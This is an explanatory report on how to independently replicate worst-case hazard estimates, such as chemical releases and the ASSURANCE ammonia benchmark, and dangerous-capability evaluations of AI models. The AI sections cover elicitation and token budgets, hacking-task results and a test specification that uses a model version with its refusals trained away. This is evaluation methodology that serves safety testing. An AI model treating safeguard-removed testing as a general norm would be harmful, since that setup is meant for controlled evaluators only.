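# Independent replication of worst-case hazard estimates and dangerous-capability evaluations

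## Worst-case estimates, dangerous-capability tests and what it means to repeat them

A worst-case estimate is a calculation of how bad the most severe credible event would be, and often of how likely it is. Governments and companies use such estimates to plan evacuations, site chemical plants and decide whether a reactor may run. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a power company's computers. AI developers and governments use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. In both fields, the first result often comes from a single team, which often works for the organisation that owns the plant or the model. In an independent replication, a second organisation repeats the work and compares its results with the first team's. It can repeat the work in several different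 ways, and the errors it finds depend on which it chooses.

### How analysts build a hazard estimate

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix on nuclear plants, gives the formula:

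R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}c

Here Sᵢ is a scenario, meaning the exact sequence of events and its starting conditions, Lᵢ is its likelihood and Xᵢ is its consequences. The small c stands for "complete", meaning that the set should contain every scenario that matters. Nobody can confirm this from the result, because a scenario the analysts never thought of adds nothing to the total, and its absence doesn't show.

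The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* sets out the calculation for reactors in three stages. First, analysts pick an event that upsets the plant, such as a burst pipe, and draw a tree of what could follow, with branches for whether each safety system works and whether operators do the right thing. They estimate the frequency of every path that ends in a damaged reactor core and add the frequencies up. Second, they work out how the containment structures would respond on each of those paths and how much radioactivity would get out. Third, they estimate the cancers and contaminated land that the release would cause, given the weather, population and evacuation. Combining consequences with frequencies gives results such as the NRC's example of a one-in-a-million chance that a person living near the plant receives a dose equal to a chest X-ray. Modern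 assessments also examine how confident the analysts are in their answers, which the NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project* describes as uncertainty analysis.

A bounding worst case deliberately excludes frequency. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires one from companies that hold large amounts of certain toxic chemicals. EPA's guidance for chemical distributors, *Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999), calls frequency "not an allowable consideration", and its *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario* says the company need not name a cause. For a toxic gas, the company assumes that the largest single vessel empties over ten minutes, at ground level and in nearly still air. It then calculates how far the cloud travels before it thins to a concentration that nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without serious harm.

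The guidance gives a formula for this, D = A × Q^B, where D is the distance in miles, Q is the release rate in pounds per minute, and A and B are constants for the gas and the terrain. For a tank that holds 20,000 pounds of sulfur dioxide, Q is 2,000. In open country, A is 0.165 and B is 0.5562, so D is 11.3 miles. In a town, where buildings stir the air and dilute the cloud faster, A is 0.0726 and B is 0.5419, so D is about 4.5 miles.

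A probability estimate for the same tank would look nothing like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loading hose bursts once in 100 years, the shut-off valve sticks one time in ten, and the wind blows towards the nearest village a fifth of the time. Gas then reaches the village about once in 5,000 years. The 11.3 miles has no likelihood attached to it, while the once-in-5,000-years figure belongs to a smaller and more ordinary accident, so neither number can confirm or contradict the other. (Companies also have to analyse an alternative release, and the regulation, as J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program* (2022) reprints it, requires that one to be more likely than the worst case.)

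Despite its name, a worst-case estimate can be too low as well as too high. EPA warns that its simple method may overestimate distances and that more complex models of a particular site may give shorter ones. But the same guidance lets a company consider only the largest vessel, even if pipes connect it to others. If two of the sulfur dioxide tanks emptied together in open country, the formula would give a distance of about 17 miles, but the company would not have to report that as its worst case.

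### How evaluators build a dangerous-capability test

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists abilities that worry evaluators, including dual-use knowledge of cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear matters, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomy that could lead to loss of control. The parts of a test are easier to see in a harmless, invented example than in any of these.

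Suppose that repairing radios were dangerous. An evaluator starts with a threat scenario, in which a person with no training in electronics repairs a broken radio with an AI model's help. The evaluator then creates 50 tasks, each a simulated radio with one hidden fault, and the model can order measurements and swap parts. The next step is elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, a computing budget and training to bring out the model's best performance. Here the model gets a parts manual, a calculator and a budget of one million tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per radio. A program checks whether each radio picks up a test signal, and the score is the number of radios repaired. The model repairs 21, which is below the developer's capability threshold of 30, the level of dangerous capability at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are needed.

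The evaluator could instead run an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. For example, a hundred novices might each get a real broken radio and a day to fix it, with half allowed to use the model and the other half only ordinary web search. This costs far more than a simulation but is closer to the threat scenario, since a model that is good at repairing simulated radios can still be bad at coaching a beginner through a real repair. Methods for such comparisons are still unsettled. On November 24, 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft for public comment titled *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.

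Real tests often fall between these two designs. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre and released in October 2026. It has 600 chemistry questions, which experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. Scale ran about 30 models on it. The models were right about half the time, and the best model about 67% of the time. Scale's research lead said the aim was to study how much uplift a novice could get, but the questions measure that only indirectly, because they cover what the model can answer and no novice takes part.

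Two competent evaluators are most likely to differ in elicitation, because it has no natural stopping point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which lists fine-tuning (further training on the capability in question), teams of models working together, and whatever tools raise performance most. The policy ties the effort to the resources that real attackers would have. The assessment scored this element at 75% and found too little detail on what those resources were and how much computing went into the fine-tuning, both of which a second evaluator would need to know.

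### Why a capability score is a floor

Suppose another evaluator gives the same model the same 50 radios, with ten million tokens for each, and the model mends 33, which is over the threshold. The earlier score of 21 was accurate for a small token budget. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a testing configuration if it doesn't explain how the capability was elicited.

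The effect is large in practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, varied the token budget on its suite of hacking exercises and estimated each model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens moved the estimate for the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The estimate rises because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through, and no model managed it on fewer than 30 million tokens.

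AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many attackers could afford. AISI did this work with the security company Irregular. Each used its own private exercises, and both found that success rates kept rising well past the usual token limits. To show why this matters, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens but might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold.

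More computing does not always improve a model's score. On HealthBench, a medical test, the scores of every model that AISI tried levelled off within the usual budget. The gains seem strongest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores can level off either because extra computing is useless for the task or because the test protocol gave the model no way to use it.

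A test can miss an ability for reasons other than budget. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed an exercise about attacking industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-computer part, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at such attacks. A test can also be too easy. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow hacking exercises takes a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% on the longest tasks, so AISI could not tell where their ability ended.

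Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, were early to state the general limit that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) calls this "a commonplace". The lower bound holds only if the successes are real, a condition people tend to leave out. If the model could open a file listing the hidden faults, or the list had leaked into its training data, 33 mended radios would not establish a lower bound. Scale kept the DualChem questions private for this reason.

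The asymmetry changes what a second result means. If a second laboratory gets 12 radios where the first got 21, the most likely explanation is weaker elicitation, and the 21 stands unless someone shows that those successes were false. If the second laboratory gets 33, the lower bound on capability rises. A larger hazard estimate does not replace a smaller one in this way. When one team calculates 11 miles and another calculates 5, either may be right, and a planner who simply adopts the larger number may evacuate people unnecessarily.

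### Four kinds of check

In a re-run, a second team repeats the analysis with the first team's inputs, tasks and code. In a re-implementation, the second team answers the same precisely defined question with its own code or test set-up. In an independent derivation, the second team starts from the broad question and chooses its own scenarios, data and methods, as seven teams did for one ammonia plant. A review examines the first team's reasoning and evidence without repeating the calculation or test.

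The sulfur dioxide tank shows how these differ. Suppose the site has two connected tanks in open country, and the first team makes three mistakes. Its spreadsheet uses the constants for towns instead of those for open country, so it calculates 4.5 miles. Someone then copies the figure into the report as 5.4. The team also assumes that only one of the tanks could empty.

A re-run catches the copying slip because the spreadsheet returns 4.5 miles again, but it can't expose an error in the spreadsheet itself. A re-implementation, using a new program and describing the site as open country, gives 11.3 miles and shows that the spreadsheet is faulty. It still misses the second tank, because the question was precisely defined to cover only one. A team doing an independent derivation asks how far gas from this site could hurt people, assumes both tanks empty, and gets 17 miles. That is very different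 from the original estimate, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the constants and how much from the scenario. A good reviewer with a site plan might spot the pipe connecting the tanks in an afternoon, without calculating anything, but would quite possibly never open the spreadsheet.

| Check | Arithmetic or copying | Code | Inputs | Method | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
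| Re-run | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Re-implementation | Yes | Yes | Only if the second team gathers its own | Rarely | No |
| Independent derivation | Reveals a gap, not its cause | Reveals a gap, not its cause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Review | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

Even the "yes" entries hold only if the two teams have not made a shared error, which is a mistake both make because they rely on the same data, model, assumption or training.

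The same checks apply to the radio test. Re-running a hazard calculation should normally reproduce the original number, but AI models usually generate text partly at random, so a faithful re-run of the radio test might give 19 or 23 where the first gave 21. A re-implementation would keep the 50 radios and the stated budget but rebuild the software around them. An independent derivation might replace the simulated radios with a trial involving novices.

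Published work does not always fit one row of the table. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an outside researcher applied the time-horizon method of METR, a non-profit evaluator, to five sets of hacking tasks. This is close to a re-implementation, but METR had measured mostly software engineering, so the result extends METR's finding more than it checks it. The researcher found that horizons doubled about every 5 months. AISI found a doubling time of 4.7 months, using its own tasks, a stricter success rate and a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI also found that its trend for models from the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the token budget, so the similarity of the two figures does not establish a fixed rate of AI progress.

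### Who does the checking

National laboratories do much of the work on physical hazards. These are government-funded research centres, such as Sandia and Lawrence Livermore in the United States, that maintain their own simulation codes. Regulators such as the NRC and the EPA set the rules for estimates and can examine what companies submit.

Outside checking of AI models is newer. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) called the ecosystem for it under-developed, and developers still do much of the testing of their own models. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff.

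Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, who frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Later that year the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but much of its published work carries the old name. AP's November 2026 report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes a centre that has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

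The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, connects public bodies from ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. In 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers elicitation and how to make two evaluations comparable. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises this guidance. The best-known non-profit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), whose time-horizon method other evaluators now use on their own tasks.

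## Defining the scenario: seven risk analyses of one ammonia plant

A second team can't repeat an estimate until it knows exactly which event the first team analysed. Much of the evidence on how hard this is to establish comes from ASSURANCE, a European research project that ran from May 1998 to April 2001, in which seven teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results. Some of the estimates differed by a factor of thousands, often because the teams had understood the same scenario differently.

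### How the project worked

The store supplied a fertiliser factory with ammonia, a toxic gas. It could hold 15,000 tonnes as a cold liquid in one tank and another 1,000 tonnes under pressure in ten smaller ones. The ammonia arrived by ship, truck and pipeline. The seven teams came from six countries and included a consultancy, a university, several research institutes and Britain's workplace safety regulator. Two more organisations, Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran the exercise.

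Every team started from the same information. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) explain in *ASSURANCE* that the teams read the plant's documents, visited it once for two days and then sent in many questions. Where an answer was still missing, all the teams adopted the same assumption. To keep conditions equal, all contact with the plant's staff went through the coordinators. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues point out in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that risk analysts normally deal with a plant's staff directly, and that without this contact, misunderstandings about the plant may have had an unusually large influence.

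The owner took part on condition that nobody identified the plant. The coordinators therefore invented its surroundings and weather, and placed more people nearby than lived there. The published tables identify the teams only by number, and the teams' own reports remain unpublished, partly because they refer to confidential documents. The invented details did little harm to the comparison, since every team used the same ones. The lack of published reports is a bigger problem, because when one team's figure is a thousand times another's, outsiders can't read how either team arrived at its figure.

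Each team first looked for hazards in its own way and chose which ones to calculate. The teams then met and agreed on 11 reference scenarios, which each team calculated with its own data and models, along with the scenarios it had found itself. Finally, they recalculated some cases with more of the inputs fixed. The first stage was an independent derivation, and the later ones were closer to re-implementations. If the coordinators had handed out the 11 scenarios at the start, nobody could have learned whether the teams would find the important hazards unaided.

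### What the teams agreed on

No two teams used exactly the same method. Some started from a large release and worked back to its causes, some took each device in turn and asked what would happen if it failed, and some used checklists. All seven identified the most important hazards, although their lists differed a lot in the details. This is encouraging, because a team can't tell from its own analysis which scenarios it has missed. But ammonia storage was a familiar technology, and the checklists drew on past accidents. Teams facing a new kind of hazard would not have that help.

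Six of the teams calculated frequencies, and they largely agreed on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. Four of the six rated a break at the arm that unloads ammonia ships as the most likely reference scenario. All six put the bursting of a truck's tank at or near the bottom. A team that overestimates every frequency tenfold still gets the order right, so the agreement is useful for deciding what to fix first, but much less useful for deciding whether to build houses nearby.

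The seventh team ranked the accidents in almost the reverse order. It counted barriers, the independent things that had to fail before an accident could happen, rather than calculating frequencies. A single failure was enough for a truck's unloading arm to come loose, and one or two for a truck's tank to burst, so the team rated these as the most likely accidents. A break at the ship's arm needed four failures, so the team rated it among the least likely.

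A count like this does not measure how strong each barrier is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a truck's tank has one barrier, its steel shell, which fails once in a million years. The ship's arm has four barriers, but each fails one time in ten, and eight ships a year test them. The arm then fails 8 × 0.1⁴ = 0.0008 times a year, or once in 1,250 years, which is 800 times as often as the tank, even though the arm has four times as many barriers.

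### How far apart the numbers were

The project's final report gives the frequencies in two tables. One has the teams' first calculations. The other, a closing summary, mostly has figures that the teams recalculated after agreeing on common assumptions. The table below shows the ratio of the teams' highest figure to their lowest for six of the reference scenarios. The release rates and distances come from the closing summary. "Distance" is how far the cloud travels, in a light wind and stable air, before it thins to 6,200 parts per million, a concentration that would kill about 1% of people exposed to it for half an hour.

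| Scenario | Frequency, first calculation | Frequency, closing summary | Release rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 | 3 | 43 |
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 | 9 | 3 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 | not given | 7 |
| Large refrigerated tank bursts | 100 | 100 | not given | 19 |
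| Ship's tank bursts | 250 | 250 | not given | 154 |

Across all the scenarios in the closing summary, the ratio ranges from 6 to about 14,000 for frequency and from 3 to 154 for distance.

Each team also combined all its scenarios into one overall result. At a frequency of one accident in 100,000 years, the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, or from 20 to 200 without the most pessimistic team. A Dutch rule for tolerable risk would have allowed only 10 people at that frequency, so the plant failed the test by every team's estimate. The teams agreed partly because the invented population around the plant was exaggerated, which put every result well over the limit.

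Other decisions would have depended on which team's analysis was used. A planner who wanted to keep homes out of the lethal zone around a burst pressurised tank would have kept them 570 metres away using one team's figures and 3,800 metres away using another's. In *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Abrahamsson (2002) argues that comparing such results with official risk limits is "a fairly arbitrary exercise" unless the analysts describe their uncertainties.

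### The length of a pipe

Much of the spread in the first calculations came from different assumptions about the plant, rather than from the physics of how ammonia escapes and disperses. Analysts usually estimate how often a pipe breaks by multiplying a standard failure rate per metre by the pipe's length. For the 8-inch pipe that fed the store, the teams assumed lengths from 10 to 1,000 metres. At a failure rate of one in ten million per metre per year, which is close to what several of them used, 10 metres of pipe would break once in a million years and 1,000 metres once in 10,000 years. The choice of length alone therefore changes the estimated frequency by a factor of 100.

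The confusion came from the coordinators' wording of the scenario, which placed the break "just after the pipe becomes aerial" and so specified a point but no length of pipe. The reference scenarios came from the list of the team that counted barriers. That team needed to know where the pipe broke, but it didn't need a length because its calculations never multiplied anything by length.

Such differences multiply. For the 10-inch pipe, one team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year. Another assumed 900 metres in use all year, and a failure rate twice as high. Multiplying the differences in length (9 times), hours (about 440 times) and failure rate (2 times) gives a factor of roughly 8,000. The frequencies the teams reported, 2 in 100 million a year and 1.7 in 10,000 a year, are about that far apart. When the coordinators told everyone to assume 10 metres of pipe in use for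 8,000 hours a year, the gap between these two teams fell to a factor of two. Only that remaining factor reflected a real disagreement about how often pipes break, and the rest came from facts that the plant's staff could have supplied.

One difference in assumptions can also offset another. The team that assumed only 10 metres for the feed pipe should have had the lowest frequency, but it reported the highest because it added damage from external impacts, which dominated its total.

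Fixing the inputs did not bring the estimates closer together in every scenario. For the truck's unloading arm, the highest frequency was still 14,000 times the lowest. One team had split the event into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves by accident, a defective joint and a badly connected joint. It found published data only for the first and guessed the other three, which made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues call this figure exceptionally pessimistic, and without it the ratio falls to 40. But the scenario's wording covered an arm that comes loose as well as one that breaks, and a moving truck could pull the arm loose, so the other five teams may instead have been too optimistic.

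For the truck's tank, the spread grew from 150 to 3,100, which the project's report does not explain. Nearly all of the change comes from one team, whose figure rose more than 600-fold. Its first figure matches a burst rate of 6.5 in a million per year multiplied by ten hours of exposure a year. With the 15 hours that all teams were now supposed to use, the same calculation gives about 11 in a billion, but the second table has 4.7 in a million, about 400 times more. Perhaps somebody left out the exposure time, a mistake that a re-run would catch quickly.

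### What the teams meant by "catastrophic rupture"

The scenario for the large refrigerated tank specified only a "catastrophic rupture". The tank had a steel shell inside a concrete wall. Some teams assumed that the entire contents reached the air at once. Others assumed that the steel broke but the concrete held, so ammonia could escape only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One assumed that 40% of the roof failed. Their distances ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. The choice also affects the frequency. One team analysed both a contained and an uncontained leak, and estimated that the contained leak was 25 times as likely.

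Lauridsen and colleagues rated the causes of disagreement from one to five stars, and only the definition of the scenario got five. They gave four stars to the failure frequencies of loading arms and pressurised tanks, and to the choice between models for gas that is heavier or lighter than air. Three-star causes included the time before someone closes a valve, the differences between dispersion programs, and how cautious each analyst was. The release rate from a short pipe got one star because the teams all used much the same equation for it. The ratings are the coordinators' judgement from a single plant, and the coordinators warn that other plants and other kinds of analysis may differ.

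Some of the disagreement came from a gap in knowledge that clearer wording would not have fixed. When cold liquid ammonia spills onto water, part of it dissolves and part evaporates, and the teams' estimates of the evaporated share ranged from 8% to 60%. This contributed to the widest spread in distances to a given concentration, from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. The true spread may be wider, because two teams gave exactly 10 kilometres both for that concentration and for one six times lower, which the cloud would reach only further out. Their calculations probably stopped at 10 kilometres.

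### Earlier and later benchmarks

ASSURANCE followed a similar exercise in which 11 teams analysed an ammonia store between 1988 and 1990 (Amendola, Contini and Ziomas, *Journal of Hazardous Materials*, 1992). According to Markert and colleagues, the results of that exercise also differed greatly, but the organisers couldn't trace the causes in enough detail. ASSURANCE was divided into stages, with a workshop after each, so that the organisers could trace them.

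The older exercise had one feature that more replications should copy. A project record in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes a plan for the consultancy Technica to analyse the plant twice with its own program, once quickly with the default settings and once in detail. A Dutch ministry would separately do the quick analysis with the same program. Comparing the two quick analyses isolates the effect of the team, and comparing Technica's two analyses isolates the effect of the method. When two analyses differ in both team and method, as in most of ASSURANCE, nobody can separate the effects afterwards. The owner's terms also seem to have been looser, since another CORDIS record names the plant.

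In a still earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams' estimates. A team's margin of error is therefore a poor guide to what a second team will find.

In the third exercise in the series, Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007, *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*) had national authorities review an existing risk analysis of a disguised Hungarian plant, as an inspector would, to see how far their judgements differed. This is closer to a regulator's daily work, but the reviewers started from scenarios that someone else had chosen.

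### Comparing the steps as well as the answer

ASSURANCE required each team to submit its intermediate results, including frequencies, release rates and how the gas spread, so a replicator can see where the estimates begin to differ. In the EPA formula for sulfur dioxide, distance grows roughly with the square root of the release rate. If ammonia behaves similarly, the ninefold difference in release rate for the truck's unloading arm should lead to a threefold difference in distance, and the teams' distances did differ about threefold. For the 10-inch pipe, the release rates differed threefold, which would account for less than a twofold difference in distance, but the distances differed 43-fold. By this rough check, most of that gap must come from later steps, such as how the liquid spreads and evaporates and how the gas drifts, so a replicator could start with those.

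Nuclear analysts have since taken this further. *A Benchmark Comparison of Level 3 Probabilistic Safety Assessment Codes* (van Oudenaren, Grupa and colleagues, 2024) compared programs that estimate the harm from a reactor accident. Six institutions each used their own program to model the same invented release, in which three radioactive substances escape for an hour from a 20-metre stack on a flat plain. They did this for 12 fixed kinds of weather. The organisers collected results at each step of the calculation, because each program is a chain of models in which one feeds the next, and comparing only the final figures reveals little.

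In the first calculations, the programs' highest estimate of the concentration in the air near the ground was as little as 1.6 times the lowest in unstable, dry weather, and up to 16 times the lowest in stable, wet weather. Their estimates of the dose from breathing in radioactive material were close, at least in unstable, dry weather, but those of the dose from contaminated ground could differ more than tenfold. Estimates of the lifetime risk of cancer, the last step, sometimes differed more than a hundredfold.

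Van Oudenaren and colleagues divided the doses by the concentrations to test each dose model separately from the weather model before it. Suppose one program gives a concentration of 2 units and a dose of 6, while another gives 10 and 30. The doses differ by a factor of five, but both programs turn one unit of concentration into three units of dose, so the whole gap comes from how they model the spread of the plume.

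Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, report that the benchmark, which finished in 2026, took three rounds of calculation, with repeated clarification of the case. This reduced what they call the "user effect", the differences caused by how people interpret a case or choose settings. A replicator should do the same but keep the first-round answers, because they show how far apart competent teams end up when nobody clarifies the case, as usually happens in real decisions.

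Intermediate results are just as useful when two answers match. *PHAST Modelling of the Desert Tortoise and FLADIS Ammonia Trials* (McGillivray, Harper and colleagues, 2022) describes how four organisations used the same program and the same supplied measurements to simulate past field trials with ammonia. One trial had released a jet of mostly liquid ammonia. Three of the organisations modelled it that way, but the fourth modelled a jet of mostly vapour. The four sets of predicted concentrations still agreed well, so comparing them would not have revealed that one organisation had simulated a different event.

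In another group of trials, the predictions differed by up to a factor of four, and the intermediate figures showed why. For some of these trials, the supplied temperature and pressure were so close to the boundary between liquid and gas that the program treated the release as vapour. Three organisations accepted this, while the fourth took its starting conditions from a separate database and correctly modelled a liquid. One organisation had to widen the hole in its simulation from 6 to 22 millimetres to release the specified amount of ammonia, which was a warning sign. Stating that the release was liquid would have defined it better than the precise numbers the organisers supplied.

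### The specification to write first

A replication should therefore begin with a written specification of the scenario. The second team drafts it from what the first team published, and the first team corrects it. The invented radio test from the previous section shows what the specification should contain. Two careful teams could run quite different versions of that test, even though it seemed well defined.

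| Item | Specification for the radio test | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | A person with no training in electronics who does exactly what the model advises. In the simulation the model works alone, and nobody gives it hints. | One team's prompts come from an engineer and contain useful advice. |
| Tools | The parts manual as searchable text, a calculator, simulated measurements and part swaps. No internet access. | One team supplies the manual as scanned images that the model can't search. |
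| Time | One attempt per radio and one million tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. There is no limit in hours. A radio is a failure if the tokens run out. | One team counts only what the model writes, which makes its budget much larger. |
| Success criterion | The radio picks up the test signal after at most three part swaps. The score is the number of such radios out of 50. | A model that replaces every part "repairs" the radio without finding the fault. |
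| Model version | The developer's exact version number and the date of the test, with the model's reasoning effort at its highest setting. | The developer updates the model between the two tests but keeps its name. |
| Safeguards | Off. Both teams use a version that the developer has trained not to refuse, with no filters on its answers. | One team tests the public version and counts its refusals as failed repairs. |

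The specification should also list the intermediate results that both teams will record for each radio: whether the model found the fault, how many tokens it used, whether any tool broke down and whether the model refused. Suppose the model repairs 21 radios in the first team's test and 12 in the second's, and a statistical test suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model ran out of tokens on 4 radios in the first test and 15 in the second, the teams should check how each of them counts tokens. If the model found the same number of faults in both tests but repaired fewer radios in the second, they should check the part swaps and the test signal.

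For a re-implementation, the second team needs every row. For an independent derivation, it should get only the broad question, which here is how much the model could help an untrained person repair radios, and write its own specification before reading the first team's. The two teams can then compare specifications before they compare scores, much as the ASSURANCE teams compared their lists of hazards before they calculated the reference scenarios.

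Even a careful specification needs a trial run. The ASSURANCE coordinators defined their reference scenarios carefully, but Lauridsen and colleagues still found misunderstandings about the plant's data and the scenarios after the teams had done their calculations. In the radio test, both teams could first test the same radio and compare their records line by line, so that if they had misunderstood something, they would have to redo the work on only one radio.

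## Choosing a second team and judging its independence

A written specification fixes what the second team will calculate, but how well that calculation checks the first team's result depends on who the second team is. If it reuses the first team's measurements, software and habits, it also repeats the mistakes in them, and the two answers may match because they share those mistakes.

### What two teams can share

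Independence is a matter of degree, and a team can be independent in some respects but not others. The table gives an invented problem for each thing that two teams might share, using the earlier examples of the sulfur dioxide tank and the radio test.

| Shared | Two teams analysing the tank | Two teams testing the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Both use the owner's figure for the tank's contents, which is out of date. | Both use the same 50 radios, and the list of faults has leaked into the model's training data. |
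| Code | Both run the same program, which has a bug in its terrain setting. | Both use the same test software, which cuts off the model's longer answers. |
| Method | Both assume that only one tank can empty. | Both test the model alone, although the threat is a novice working with the model. |
| Training | Both learned from a course that never mentioned connecting pipes. | Both learned elicitation at the same company and know the same tricks. |
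| Funding | The owner pays both and may hire them again. | The developer pays both and may hire them again. |
| Authority to publish | The owner can stop either report. | The developer can stop either report. |

Shared data, code, methods and training can lead two honest teams into the same mistake. Payment gives both teams a reason to favor the same result, and whoever can veto publication decides which results anyone else sees. Some sharing is deliberate. For example, analysts for different nuclear plants may start from one jointly built earthquake model, but agreement between them is then no evidence that the model is right.

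### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, the full chance is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

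The report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Multiplying these gives one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, so almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

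The correction matters only when the stated chance is tiny. With the same assumptions, a stated chance of 10% would hardly change. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so we can in practice conclude from the figure only that the risk is negligible if the physics is right.

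Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals faced the scrutiny that the top ones do. They also cite hospital studies that suggest staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Neither figure is about risk analyses, but together they suggest that one in a thousand is more likely to be too low than too high as a guess at how often careful arguments are flawed.

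The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to defend. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make the thing dangerous, and someone who also puts this chance at one in a billion will end up back at the report's figure. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows what value to use, but they argue that when the stated chance is tiny, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. They add that even someone who is 90% sure that this approach is mistaken should move from one in a billion to about one in ten million. That seems right for hazards with a plausible mechanism, but it makes the one in a million an illustration of the problem rather than an estimate.

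Before an American collider started up, physicists calculated that the chance of its creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps, so an error rate of just one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found one. The calculation relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through natural collisions of the same kind. But observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are, so this evidence was weaker than it seemed. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was even lower than the original, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the safety report's conclusion seems to have been right despite the flaw.

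Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation, which is useful when choosing a second team. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. A second team that only checked the arithmetic would have got 4 to 8 megatons again. Only a team that built its own model could have found the mistake, and only if its members hadn't also learned to ignore lithium-7.

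### How much a second team adds

If a second argument is independent of the first, the chance that both are flawed is smaller than the chance that either one is. How much smaller depends on how strongly their flaws go together. If each team's work is flawed with probability q, and the flaws have correlation r, then:

P(both flawed) = q² + r × q × (1 − q)

At r = 0 a flaw in one team's work tells you nothing about the other's, and at r = 1 the teams are always right or wrong together. For teams that each have a 1% chance of a flaw (q = 0.01), the formula gives:

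| Correlation r | Chance that both are flawed | Reduction compared with one team |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.0031 | 3.3 times |
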